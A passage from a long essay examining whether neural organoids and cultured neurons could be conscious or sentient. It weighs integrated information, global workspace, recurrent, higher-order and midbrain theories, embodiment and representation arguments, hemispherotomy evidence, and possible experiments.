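Since the theory holds that consciousness *is* integrated information, the pair that copy each other must have some experience, however slight, while the pair that copy only themselves have none. Any minimum size would have to come from outside the theory. In 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi still wrote that a photodiode, a single light detector, presumably has no experience of light and dark. But Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* that the theory permits minimal consciousness even in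 something that simple.

### From two units to a dish

The neurons in a monolayer connect densely and in loops, so some or all of them almost certainly form a complex. If a cluster of a few hundred neurons had a higher φ than the full sheet, then under recent versions of the theory the cluster would have the experience instead of the sheet, and a dish might contain many tiny subjects. Owen and colleagues conclude that an organoid meets the theory's condition if its neurons have enough two-way connections to produce a maximum of integrated information. The higher that maximum, the more conscious the organoid would be.

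According to the theory, organoids joined into an assembloid would remain separate subjects if they were loosely connected, but would become one subject if the connections were strong enough. Balduzzi and Tononi describe the reverse case in people, whose experience they think splits in two when surgeons cut the fibres between the brain's hemispheres.

Nobody can calculate φ for real tissue. *Beyond mimicry* notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the system. Even if each of the 60 electrodes in the navigation experiment recorded a single neuron, there would be 2⁵⁹ − 1 ways to divide those neurons into two groups, or nearly 600 million billion. Each electrode actually picks up a blend of many neurons, and Balduzzi and Tononi show that treating a group of units as one can produce a large φ where the true value is zero. In their example, each of the n units in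 a lower block copies its partner in an upper block. The system has n bits of integrated information when each block is treated as one unit, but φ for the whole is zero when the units are examined individually, because the pairs are not connected to each other.

The definition of integrated information isn't settled either. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight units and found that no two agreed consistently. Two versions of the theory might therefore rank the same two cultures differently.

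Simulations give a rough reason to expect low φ in present tissue. In the small networks that Balduzzi and Tononi simulated, φ was low when the units were all silent or all firing, and highest in between. Birch describes cortical organoids that alternated between long quiet periods and short bursts in which the network fired together. If φ varies the same way in organoids, such an organoid would spend much of its time in the two states where φ is lowest.

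### Why critics reject the theory, and how defenders answer

Many critics think a theory is refuted if it implies that two units copying each other have experience. Owen and colleagues raise a version of this problem for laboratory tissue. The cells of a kidney organoid also affect one another, so on this theory the organoid could be conscious, possibly even more conscious than a brain organoid. Yet people ask whether brain organoids are conscious precisely because they are made of neurons.

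The computer scientist Scott Aaronson strengthened the objection in 2014 by pointing out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Owen and colleagues also mention an argument by Doerig and others that the theory is either false or outside science. A network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that responds to inputs in the same way, at least over a limited time. Under the theory, one can be conscious and the other not, even though no behavioural experiment could tell them apart.

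Defenders of the theory can accept that very simple systems are conscious, because people have no reliable intuitions about what it is like to be a pair of switches. The theory also gives these systems so little consciousness that it may conflict with common sense less than it seems to. Owen and colleagues add that global workspace theory might also count some systems of only a few units as conscious.

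The better defence of the theory is that it explains otherwise puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum has many neurons but seems to add nothing to experience. Early in the night, consciousness fades even though cortical neurons stay about as active as in quiet wakefulness. Consciousness also fades or disappears during a generalised seizure, when these neurons fire more strongly and more in step. Balduzzi and Tononi explain these facts by saying that strictly modular networks aren't integrated, and that networks whose parts all do the same thing carry little information.

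These successes support the modest claim that integration has something to do with consciousness within a human brain. They give much less support to the claim that integration produces experience wherever it occurs, and only that second claim would let us judge whether neural tissue in a dish is conscious. Birch distinguishes the two claims and regards the second as speculation without empirical support. This seems right, because all the evidence comes from complete brains, in which integration varies while much else stays the same.

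Even if the theory is true, tissue that it counts as conscious isn't necessarily sentient. Birch notes that Tononi's group has not yet offered a theory of valence, which is what makes an experience feel good or bad. Owen and colleagues write that an organoid would feel pain only if its pattern of causes and effects resembled the one that corresponds to pain in the human brain. Nobody has worked out what that pattern is, so a laboratory couldn't test an organoid for it.

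### Global workspace theory

In the 1980s Bernard Baars suggested that the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously, plus a workspace with very limited room. Perceptions and thoughts compete to enter the workspace. Whatever enters becomes available to all the specialised systems at once, so a person can talk about it, remember it and act on it. According to the theory, this availability makes it conscious. In the later, neural version, the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that link the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with other regions. A signal that passes a threshold sets off "ignition", a sudden burst of activity that sustains the signal and broadcasts it.

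Tissue could satisfy the theory without copying this anatomy, but it would need something to fill each role. A monolayer has no specialised systems to broadcast to. DishBrain's "sensory" and "movement" areas were only labelled patches of the same sheet. A cortical organoid has more structure but still models only one region. An assembloid has parts of different kinds, but Owen and colleagues point out that specialised systems would be hard to identify even there. Neuroscientists recognise such systems by what they do for a person, as with Broca's area and speech. If tissue neither speaks nor sees, they have little evidence except its resemblance to parts of a brain.

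Researchers disagree about how close brain organoids are to being conscious. Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, argues that the main theories rely on well-organised brain anatomy, which organoids lack. He finds that current organoids satisfy none of these theories, with integrated information theory as a possible but "dubious" exception. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think that most theories allow for conscious organoids and even predict them as the tissue matures, but they limit this claim to assembloids and organoids with several brain regions. As evidence, they cite coordinated, synchronised activity that arises spontaneously and spreads through the tissue, which they see as the beginnings of global broadcasting.

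Widespread activity is a poor sign of broadcasting. When a seizure spreads across the whole brain, the person usually loses consciousness. The theory requires a particular piece of information to reach the other systems in a form they can use, and a burst in which every neuron fires together carries very little information.

A laboratory could look for broadcasting more directly in an assembloid of four or five organoids by delivering different patterns of pulses to two of them at the same moment, at varying strengths. If the assembloid has a workspace, only one pattern should spread. Above some threshold of strength, researchers should suddenly be able to identify that pattern from the activity of every other organoid, while the other pattern stays local. If both patterns just fade with distance, the organoids are connected but don't form a workspace. Even a positive result wouldn't show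 whether the receiving organoids use the information.

### Recurrent processing and higher-order theories

When someone looks at a cup, signals pass forward through a series of visual areas, and each area responds to more complex features than the one before. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that this forward sweep is unconscious, and that experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. His theory doesn't require the signals to be broadcast to the whole brain.

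Whether grown tissue meets this requirement depends on whether the theory is biological or computational. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, a 2013 review, follows Ned Block in listing the theory as biological, meaning that it identifies consciousness with a particular process in the brain. If that process is just signals going round a loop of living neurons, a monolayer meets the requirement, because it has plenty of loops. Birch instead groups the theory with those on which a computation matters, so the loops would have to contribute to perceptual processing. This second reading is more plausible, because the spinal cord also contains loops of neurons and is not usually thought to be conscious. On this reading a monolayer fails, because it has no series of stages for signals to return through.

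The best candidate for recurrent processing would be an assembloid that joins sensory tissue, thalamus and cortex. In the Stanford pain-pathway assembloid, waves of activity travelled from the sensory end to the cortical end. To check for signals returning from the cortex, a team could silence the cortical organoid just after a stimulus and see whether the later part of the thalamic organoid's response changed. A change would show that the cortical organoid had been sending signals back. The team would then need to show that these signals helped the tissue distinguish one stimulus from another.

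Higher-order theories are much more demanding. They hold that a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. In Hakwan Lau's version, the brain monitors its own sensory signals and judges whether they reflect the world, imagination or noise. A person consciously sees a cup because some part of the brain, probably in the prefrontal cortex, treats the signal as a reliable sign of a cup.

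No such monitoring system has been found in cultured neural tissue. Wood and colleagues report that organoids can contain cells with the molecular markers of the prefrontal cortex, but these cells are scattered and lack its layered structure, and their presence doesn't show that one part of the tissue monitors another. The minimum evidence would be that firing in one part of the tissue tracks how reliable another part's response to a stimulus is, beyond what the stimulus itself explains, and that this firing changes what the tissue does next.

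Some theorists in this tradition would not treat the lack of monitoring as ruling out feeling. According to Birch, Joseph LeDoux holds in his recent work that only the more cognitively demanding kinds of consciousness need the most elaborate prefrontal mechanisms. LeDoux allows that a simpler kind, which Birch considers closer to sentience, may be far more widespread among animals.

### Midbrain theories and the inversion

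Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms locate the basis of feeling beneath the cortex, in circuits centred on the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Merker thinks these circuits combine information about the body's needs, its surroundings and its possible actions into a single model, which lets the animal decide what to do next. Panksepp identified seven basic emotional systems, largely by electrically stimulating parts of animals' brains and observing their behaviour. Solms thinks feelings register whether the body's needs are being met. Supporters also point to children born with almost no cortex, who are awake for part of the day and seem to show pleasure and distress, though researchers dispute how to interpret such cases.

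These theories are more directly about sentience than the others, and their implications for most grown tissue are the clearest. The monolayers that play Pong and the organoids that balance poles are made of cortical or similar tissue. They contain no midbrain, so on these theories they couldn't feel anything. Laboratories can grow midbrain organoids, but a ball of midbrain cells doesn't automatically do what a midbrain does. It would have to regulate the activity of other tissue and set priorities among needs, and tissue in a dish has no obvious needs except those the incubator already meets. An assembloid that included a working brainstem could be sentient on these theories. Birch thinks researchers could create one by connecting an organoid to the living brainstem of a mouse.

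Birch points out that theorists who focus on the midbrain are more willing to attribute consciousness to animals than those who focus on the neocortex, the layered cortex of mammals, but have less reason to attribute it to cortical organoids. A zebrafish has a midbrain but no neocortex, so someone who follows Merker has good reason to think it feels, while someone who ties consciousness to the neocortex has reason to doubt it. A cortical organoid has tissue like that of a developing neocortex but no midbrain, so the neocortex theorist has more reason to worry that it feels, and the follower of Merker has almost none.

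So how cautious someone is about animals is a poor guide to what they should think about organoids. Merker's theory gives a fish welfare campaigner who relies on it no reason to worry about a cortical organoid. A neuroscientist who denies that fish feel pain because they lack a neocortex can't use the same argument to rule out pain in cortical tissue.

The theories centred on the cortex are comparatively permissive, but someone who accepts one can still expect an isolated piece of cortex to have no experience. Birch notes that defenders of these theories normally give the brainstem a crucial role as well. They think of it as something like a computer's power cable, which runs no programs itself but is needed for any program to run. Present organoids have nothing that plays this role and, as far as Birch knows, show no sleep-wake cycles.

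### The 2025 experiment

The largest test so far compared the predictions of integrated information theory and global workspace theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, describes how supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

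The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team recorded brain activity with MRI in 120 of them and with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
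| Where does the brain carry the content of an experience? | Predicted the back of the cortex, correctly | Predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry it too; it carried the image's category, but little or nothing about its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | Predicted activity at the back that lasts as long as the image; found for category but not for orientation | Predicted prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it vanishes; found only the first |
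| Which areas work in step? | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back; found only brief synchrony | Predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex; absent on the agreed measure, present on another |

The missing burst was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. When the image disappears, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although 99 responded clearly when images appeared. A looser analysis found one electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, since the theory says that the connections within a network determine what it experiences. That failure is somewhat easier to excuse because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas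 that mattered most for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

Some of the results also count against other theories. Ferrante and colleagues note that higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience share the workspace theory's failed prediction. Recurrent processing theory shares some of the more successful predictions, which concerned the back of the cortex. The experiment didn't test the midbrain theories.

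The team declined to name a winner, and people still disagree about what to conclude. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the results reveal more about the limits of present measurements than about the theories, and notes that defenders of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. The recordings didn't isolate the firing of single neurons, which researchers can rarely record in people. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

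The experiment is less informative about tissue in a dish than its size suggests. Ferrante and colleagues explain that each theory has an abstract core, such as φ or the workspace, and a proposal about where in the brain to find it. They tested the proposals about location because the cores are hard to test. An organoid has no front or back of the brain, so only the cores apply to it. A theorist whose prediction failed could propose that the workspace is in another part of the brain without changing what the theory implies about organoids.

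The participants also saw every image consciously. This was a sensible way to test claims about the content of experience, because faint images could not explain a failed prediction. But it means the experiment never compared experience with its absence. It therefore did not address the first question about neural tissue in a dish, which is whether the tissue has any experience at all.

### How much weight a verdict can bear

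Lavazza (2020) argues in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* that any assessment of an organoid depends on which theory one adopts. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. Owen and colleagues apply one theory, the temporal circuit hypothesis, to organoids. The theory ties consciousness to a regular alternation between a brain network for inward attention and one for outward attention. It presupposes a self that has the experiences, and Owen and colleagues see no easy way to find out whether an organoid contains one.

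Someone unsure which theory is right might try to average the verdicts:

P(experience) = Σ P(theory) × P(experience | theory)

Suppose someone gives the strong form of integrated information theory a 5% chance of being true and is certain that, if it is, an organoid has some experience. They give the other theories the remaining 95% between them, and think there is a 0.1% chance that the organoid has some experience if one of those is true. Their overall probability that the organoid has some experience is then 5% + 0.095%, or about 5.1%.

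Nearly all of that figure comes from the part of one theory that has the least evidence. The same calculation also gives a kidney organoid about 5%, so it offers little reason to treat neural tissue differently. The figure is also only the probability of some experience, perhaps an extremely slight one. To get a probability of sentience, the person would have to multiply it by the chance that the experience feels good or bad, which the theory gives no way to estimate. Someone who sets aside the strong form of the theory, as Birch does, is left with only the small remainder, which is a guess about how closely the tissue meets requirements that nobody has measured in it.

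The evidence for all these theories also has the same gap. Researchers developed them mostly by comparing complete brains in different conditions, such as waking and deep sleep, or seeing and not seeing an image. These comparisons can show what has to change for a person to become conscious when everything else is in place, but not that the same feature would be enough by itself in a few million cells on a chip. Owen and colleagues similarly warn that a theory could be right about the human brain and still not apply directly to organoids.

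Wood and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof. Organoids develop largely without outside direction, and some contain the beginnings of networks that neuroscientists associate with consciousness, so Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness, out of all the brain's functions, should fail to appear as the tissue matures. Part of the answer is that organoids don't simply mature into brains. Kosik notes that their cells don't fully mature, and that organoids usually lack the brain's immune cells and don't reproduce the expansion of the upper cortical layers that occurs in human development. But his argument covers only current and near-future organoids, and he leaves open whether a more complete one could be conscious. Kosik and Wood's group disagree less about today's tissue than the titles of their papers suggest.

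The theories are more useful for identifying which future tissue deserves attention. Adding another million neurons to a monolayer would hardly change whether it counts as conscious under any of them. An assembloid whose thalamic and cortical tissue sent signals to each other, under the control of a working brainstem, would come closer to meeting the criteria of the recurrent, workspace and midbrain theories at once.

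## Could neural tissue become conscious without a body or a surrounding world?

A mature human brain can stay conscious after losing nearly all contact with its body and surroundings, as dreams and some kinds of paralysis show. This doesn't establish that tissue that never had a body could become conscious, and there are fair reasons to doubt that today's isolated organoids could. But those reasons don't apply to neurons in a closed loop, or to assembloids that include sensory tissue.

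Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, make the most careful case for doubt. Because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, they argue from two conditions that they think most theories share: a conscious brain must have had a body, and a conscious system must represent things. They apply these conditions only to organoids with no sensory input and no means of acting. They set aside organoids that are joined to retinal or spinal tissue, implanted in animals, or wired to robots or computers.

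### The argument from embodiment

Some philosophers think that experience is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, so that an isolated brain can no more have experiences than an isolated stomach can digest. Croxford and Bayne don't rely on this view, which is controversial even for perception and less plausible for dreams and thoughts. Their own argument is meant to work even if experience depends only on what happens inside the head:

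1. Many patterns of brain activity, such as those of seizures and dreamless sleep, don't support experience.
2. The only brains known to support it belong to organisms that have sensed the world and acted on it.
3. Sensing and acting shape a brain as it grows. Genes set up the early connections, and activity from the body and senses then strengthens some and removes others.
4. An isolated organoid gets no such shaping.
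5. So an isolated organoid is unlikely to develop the kind of activity that supports experience.

Croxford and Bayne compare consciousness to reading. We can imagine a creature that reads without ever having encountered a written word, but in practice only creatures with long exposure to written words can read.

Good evidence supports the third premise. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten never see sharply and have trouble perceiving shapes, whereas adults who develop cataracts see normally as soon as a surgeon removes them, even decades later. But poor vision is still experience, and people born with cataracts have other senses. For the argument to work, a lack of all input would have to prevent experience of any kind, and no human case tests that.

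The second premise has a selection problem. People identify conscious brains mainly by behaviour, and a brain without a body can't behave. Croxford and Bayne remark that, as far as they know, nobody has got a disembodied brain to show behaviour suggesting consciousness. That would be true whether or not such a brain could be conscious, so it isn't evidence either way. The comparison with reading is also partly circular. Reading has to be learned because writing is an invented code, but whether consciousness depends on anything like learning is in dispute.

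The argument still gives some reason to think that neural tissue without a body is unlikely to be conscious. Neurons can connect in a vast number of ways, and every arrangement known to support experience developed in a body. This will carry less weight with someone who thinks that a wide range of arrangements could support experience. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that supporters of integrated information theory have no particular reason to accept the embodiment condition.

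### Brains that lose contact with the world

Dreaming is the obvious objection to the idea that consciousness needs a body or a surrounding world, since a dreamer has vivid experiences while the brain shuts out most sensory signals and holds the muscles still. In their 2020 paper *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini considered how far such disconnection could go. They define an island of awareness as a conscious system that has no sensory input and cannot act.

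Some patients have conscious experiences while largely cut off from their bodies and surroundings. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from both the body and the outside world so that surgeons can operate, yet patients may have intense and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, many sensory signals are also blocked, and paralysis is so complete that it can look like brain death. Some patients who recover remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

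So experience needs little or no current exchange with the world. Croxford and Bayne accept this but reply that all of these brains had bodies for years beforehand. That fairly answers the counterexamples, but it adds no evidence that their condition is true.

But a history can affect present experience only through what it has left behind in the tissue. If a laboratory could give an organoid the same connections that a year of bodily life produces, the missing history should make no difference. Croxford and Bayne grant that a disembodied brain might conceivably be conscious, so their claim is best read as saying that suitable connections are very unlikely to arise without bodily life. Experiments on how neural tissue develops could overturn that claim. Croxford and Bayne also suggest that tissue resembling visual cortex may not count as visual cortex unless it grew in an embodied brain,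 but this matters only if the different origin makes the tissue work differently.

Even if an isolated organoid had experiences, it is unclear what could make them unpleasant. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, suggest that such an organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation. People find prolonged deprivation distressing, but they are used to sensory input and have plans and needs that isolation frustrates. Tissue that has never sensed anything might lack these sources of distress.

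Bayne and colleagues also discuss whole brains outside the body. In one experiment, scientists removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and many cell functions for several hours. They saw spontaneous activity at synapses but none across the whole brain. However, their preserving fluid suppressed neural activity, so the experiment couldn't show whether such a brain might regain consciousness without that fluid.

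### Human cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons have isolated large pieces of human cortex inside living patients. In a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, they cut the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient, usually a child, remains conscious with the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex can't move anything and receives no sensory signals, except smells in some cases. The child would have no way of knowing if the isolated cortex had experiences.

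Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined scalp recordings from ten children who were awake, taken before the operation and between six months and three years after it. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere, and three those of a large area towards the back of one. After removing stretches with epileptic activity, the team measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls as its frequency rises. Roughly,

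P(f) = c × f^β

where P(f) is the power at frequency f, c is a constant and β is the spectral exponent, which is normally negative. If β is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power, and if β is −3, doubling it cuts the power to an eighth. The more negative β is, the more slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and general anaesthesia.

After the operation, β became more negative on the isolated side in all ten children. Judged against recordings from 44 healthy children, the connected side looked awake, while the isolated side fell between the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep. The isolated side's waves were smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and it lacked the brief bursts that the thalamus helps to produce. Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that consciousness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, who had proposed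 such a hemisphere as a possible island, co-wrote this study, which is the main evidence against their proposal.

The evidence isn't conclusive. In one survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, sleepers in the deepest stage of non-REM sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time, but in the remaining cases they did report something. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes might also miss a small region that is more active than the rest. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raise a more general problem with another electrical measure. Scientists set its threshold for consciousness using people's behaviour or reports, which an island by definition cannot provide.

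In brain scans, however, parts of the default-mode network still rose and fell in activity together in the eight isolated hemispheres that Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues could analyse (*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, 2026). This network is a group of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Bauer and colleagues regard such coordinated activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, and can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. If they are right, the coordinated activity isn't necessary for consciousness either, and the slow waves deserve more weight than the scans.

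The isolated hemispheres had the history that Croxford and Bayne require, and were far larger and better organised than any organoid. If they are unconscious, having once had a body isn't enough for consciousness. The likely cause would be that the operation cuts off signals from the brainstem and thalamus. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections with the isolated one, but it kept those signals and stayed awake.

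Bayne and colleagues describe two ways in which inputs from deeper brain structures might matter. The inputs might only trigger the right activity in the cortex, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them, and cortex alone could be conscious. Alternatively, activity in the deeper structures might be part of what experience consists of, so that stimulating the cortex alone would never be enough.

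The size of the tissue may also affect its activity. In animal experiments cited by Bayne and colleagues, isolated pieces of cortex 10 by 6 millimetres in size were mostly quiet, with a burst of activity about every 10 to 30 seconds. Pieces of 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second. A cortical organoid is only a few millimetres across, so the long silences and short bursts that Birch describes in organoids may just be normal for a small, isolated piece of cortex.

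### Whether growing like a brain is enough

Wood and colleagues want sceptics to explain why maturing organoids would *not* become conscious. They point out that stem cells steered towards heart tissue organise themselves and start to beat when mature enough, and they expect organoids with several brain regions to develop brain functions in a similar way. They add that scientists once doubted whether human brain development could happen outside an embryo, until organoids proved them wrong.

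They also accuse sceptical neuroscientists of inconsistency. The sceptics value organoids for research because organoids develop like brains, yet they rule out consciousness, which is one of the functions brains acquire as they develop. This is a good objection to the claim that an organoid could never be conscious. It is weaker against doubts about present tissue, because a model can be accurate in some ways and not others, just as a model wing in a wind tunnel can give accurate measurements of lift but can't carry passengers.

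The comparison with the heart also supports the opposing view. The heart muscle that Takahashi and colleagues grew could beat without being part of a heart, but a clump of heart cells won't pump blood however long it matures, because pumping takes chambers, valves and vessels. Wood and colleagues in effect assume that consciousness is like beating, whereas Croxford and Bayne think it is more like pumping. Human brain cells normally give rise to consciousness, but as far as anyone knows they have done so only inside bodies, so this doesn't show which view is right.

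Kosik points out that from early on, a fetal brain has a blood supply from a beating heart and receives signals from the gut. Once the fetus moves, its brain also gets feedback from the movements. An organoid develops without any of these, and its anatomy is distorted, often with a centre that contains no cells. Kosik also distrusts claims that organoids match a fetal brain at 20 weeks or later, because it is hard to assign a small piece of such tissue to a single stage.

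Kosik also reports a finding that supports Wood and colleagues' case. Without any experience of the world, organoids develop a stable set of neurons that take part in each burst of activity in a regular way, alongside more variable neurons that may be free to form new associations. Kosik thinks this looks like a framework ready to record experience, but he denies that it is an island of awareness, because it has nothing to be aware of. That seems hasty, since dreamers are conscious without perceiving anything, although they can draw on material from waking life. Kosik himself asks whether consciousness could exist without content and leaves the question open. Wood and colleagues concede that even mature networks might be "empty houses" that work like a brain's networks but have no conscious experience.

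Both sides try to place the burden of proof on their opponents, which adds no evidence for either view. Croxford and Bayne place it on anyone who thinks a brain could be conscious without having had a body, and Wood and colleagues place it on anyone who says organoids won't become conscious.

### Organoids kept alive for five years

A common reply to the argument from natural development has been that organoids stop maturing. *Old enough to be a model?*, a 2026 review, reports that most methods produce cells resembling those of the second-trimester fetal cortex. Wood and colleagues put the limit at a stage equivalent to about 24 weeks after conception, just before or during the period when the fetal thalamus connects to the cortex.

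New evidence has weakened that reply. Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues (2025) kept organoids alive for five years, as they report in *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*. The previous record was 694 days, according to Tangermann (2026) in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, who also says that the team grew 34 organoids and checked their gene activity every six months. Each was about the size of a peppercorn and contained more than a million cells of the cerebral cortex, according to Harvard University, where the senior author works.

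As the organoids got older, their gene activity changed in ways that resembled the maturing of a human brain. Chemical tags build up on DNA with age, and the age the team estimated from them closely tracked each organoid's time in culture. In another experiment, the researchers mixed neuron-producing cells from old and young organoids. The old cells quickly made types of neuron that normally appear late in development, skipping the earlier types that the young cells were making. Since both had the same surroundings in the dish, the old cells must have carried some record of their age.

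These results show that a good deal of maturation can happen without a body, which supports Wood and colleagues. But they are evidence about the cells' age, and much weaker evidence about how the cells are wired. During its first five years, a child's brain adjusts its connections to what the child sees and does, while an organoid can grow for just as long without any such experience. An organoid made only of cortex also can't connect to a thalamus, however old it gets. So by Wood and colleagues' own standard, these organoids aren't the main candidates for consciousness.

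The experiment was also limited by neuron survival. ScienceAlert reports that the neurons behind major brain functions gradually declined in number, even though the team used a growth medium that keeps neurons firing. To test natural development better, researchers could keep an assembloid of thalamus, cortex and brainstem alive for years and check whether it began to alternate between sleep-like and wake-like activity by itself. Some of its connections might need patterned input to mature, so researchers could give half of the assembloids such input from an early age to measure how much difference it makes.

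### The argument from representation

Croxford and Bayne's other argument assumes that only a system that represents things can be conscious. They find this assumption in global workspace, recurrent processing, higher-order and midbrain theories, which disagree about what makes a representation conscious. They also argue that something is a representation only if some system uses it as one, and that isolated organoids almost certainly contain nothing that uses their activity in this way.

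They illustrate the middle step with seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach. The shape isn't a word unless someone treats it as one. Similarly, a burst of neural firing doesn't stand for anything just because it resembles a pattern that stands for something in a person's brain.

Croxford and Bayne argue that an organoid could not simply inherit representations from human biology. The human cortex contains maps of the body, in which neighbouring areas correspond to neighbouring body parts, and genes begin to lay these out before birth. But the maps need activity from the body to mature, according to Croxford and Bayne. They argue that even a perfect copy wouldn't be enough, because a 3D-printed model of the map would have the right layout but represent nothing unless something used it.

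The printed model is a poor comparison in one respect, because it does nothing, while neurons in an organoid constantly affect one another. But for a group of cells to use another group's activity, it probably isn't enough to change its firing in response. The activity also has to guide something that can go well or badly depending on whether the activity is accurate. An isolated sheet of cortical cells has no obvious task of that kind, but an assembloid might, even without an outside world. If its brainstem tissue tracked how active its cortical tissue was and used that to keep the cortical tissue within working limits, the brainstem tissue would arguably represent the state of the cortical tissue.

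Birch and a co-author have suggested that, on Merker's midbrain theory, a working midbrain organoid would raise a reasonable suspicion of consciousness. Croxford and Bayne think this misreads Merker, because an isolated midbrain organoid has no information about a body or its surroundings to combine.

The argument doesn't apply to theories that don't require representation, such as integrated information theory. Croxford and Bayne reply that anyone who takes precautions with isolated organoids because of such a theory should also take them with thermostats.

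### Whether a game can stand in for a body

DishBrain and similar systems fall outside both arguments, because their neurons receive signals and affect what happens next. Croxford and Bayne say that organoids linked to a robot or computer could meet both conditions, and that there may be a strong case for caution in creating them. They treat whether such a system would be conscious as a separate question. Kosik also thinks consciousness might become a more serious possibility as researchers add robotic parts and closed loops to more brain-like circuits.

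A body does at least three things for a brain, and a game provides some much better than others. One is letting the brain act, which a game also does, though in a very limited way. Kosik thinks the Pong result has weak statistical support, and he finds it hard to see how a culture of neurons could interpret the feedback. He contrasts such systems with paralysed people who learn to move a robotic arm by thought. The electrodes in a person's brain record only a few cells, but those cells respond to the widespread activity that makes up the thought of moving. Nobody has found anything equivalent to that thought in a culture.

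A body also shapes the brain while it grows. The navigation system of Zhou and colleagues did little of this, because its neurons had already matured for about two months on the chip. The world they then met was also very small. With three possible readings of the smell and two kinds of feedback at each step, a trial of 150 steps supplied at most

150 × (log₂ 3 + log₂ 2) ≈ 390 bits

of information about the game, or about as much as 50 letters of ordinary computer text. There is no known minimum for consciousness, but this is a poor match for months of signals from a heart, a gut and moving limbs.

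A laboratory could make the comparison fairer by connecting cultures to a game as soon as their neurons begin to fire. Some cultures would control the game, while yoked cultures would receive the same pulses regardless of their own activity. If only the cultures that controlled the game developed lasting differences in the connections between their neurons, acting on a world would have shaped them in the way the embodiment argument requires.

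Finally, a body gives a brain something to keep alive, which no current game does. Engineers could let the neurons' firing control their own supply of oxygen or nutrients, so that poor control would harm them. This would bring the system closer to having needs, which matters most for sentience because many accounts tie pain and pleasure to needs. For the same reason, running the experiment out of curiosity alone would be worrying.

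### How to tell whether neurons use a representation

If researchers could work out the ball's position in Pong from a culture's firing, that would show that the firing carries information about the ball, but the researchers might be the only ones using it. To meet Croxford and Bayne's condition, the neurons themselves would have to use it. Kosik similarly says that a firing pattern that merely mirrors its input is no more evidence of vision than the image in a camera.

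One way to test this would be to hide the ball. The researchers would train a culture on Pong with a fixed encoder and decoder, then stop the signals about the ball partway through some of its flights. They would pick pairs of flights that had produced the same final pulses but in which the ball was rising in one and falling in the other. A culture that reacted only to the latest pulse would move the paddle the same way in both. If the paddle went up for the rising ball and down for the falling one, the culture must have kept some trace of the ball's direction. In symbols, the trace R would satisfy

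I(R ; D | S) > 0

which means that R carries information about the direction D beyond what the final pulses S provide.

A trace could survive without being used, much as a footprint records a walker's direction without guiding anyone. So the researchers would next change the trace. While the ball was hidden and really rising, they would stimulate the sensory area to produce the pattern that normally follows a falling ball. If the culture uses the pattern as a sign of direction, the paddle should now move down and miss:

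P(down | R set to "falling") > P(down | R set to "rising")

As a control, researchers would apply equally strong stimulation that matched neither pattern, which shouldn't push the paddle consistently either way. They would also have to make sure the stimulation wasn't reaching the movement areas directly. A predictable mistake would be especially informative, because a representation can be wrong about the world and still guide what a system does.

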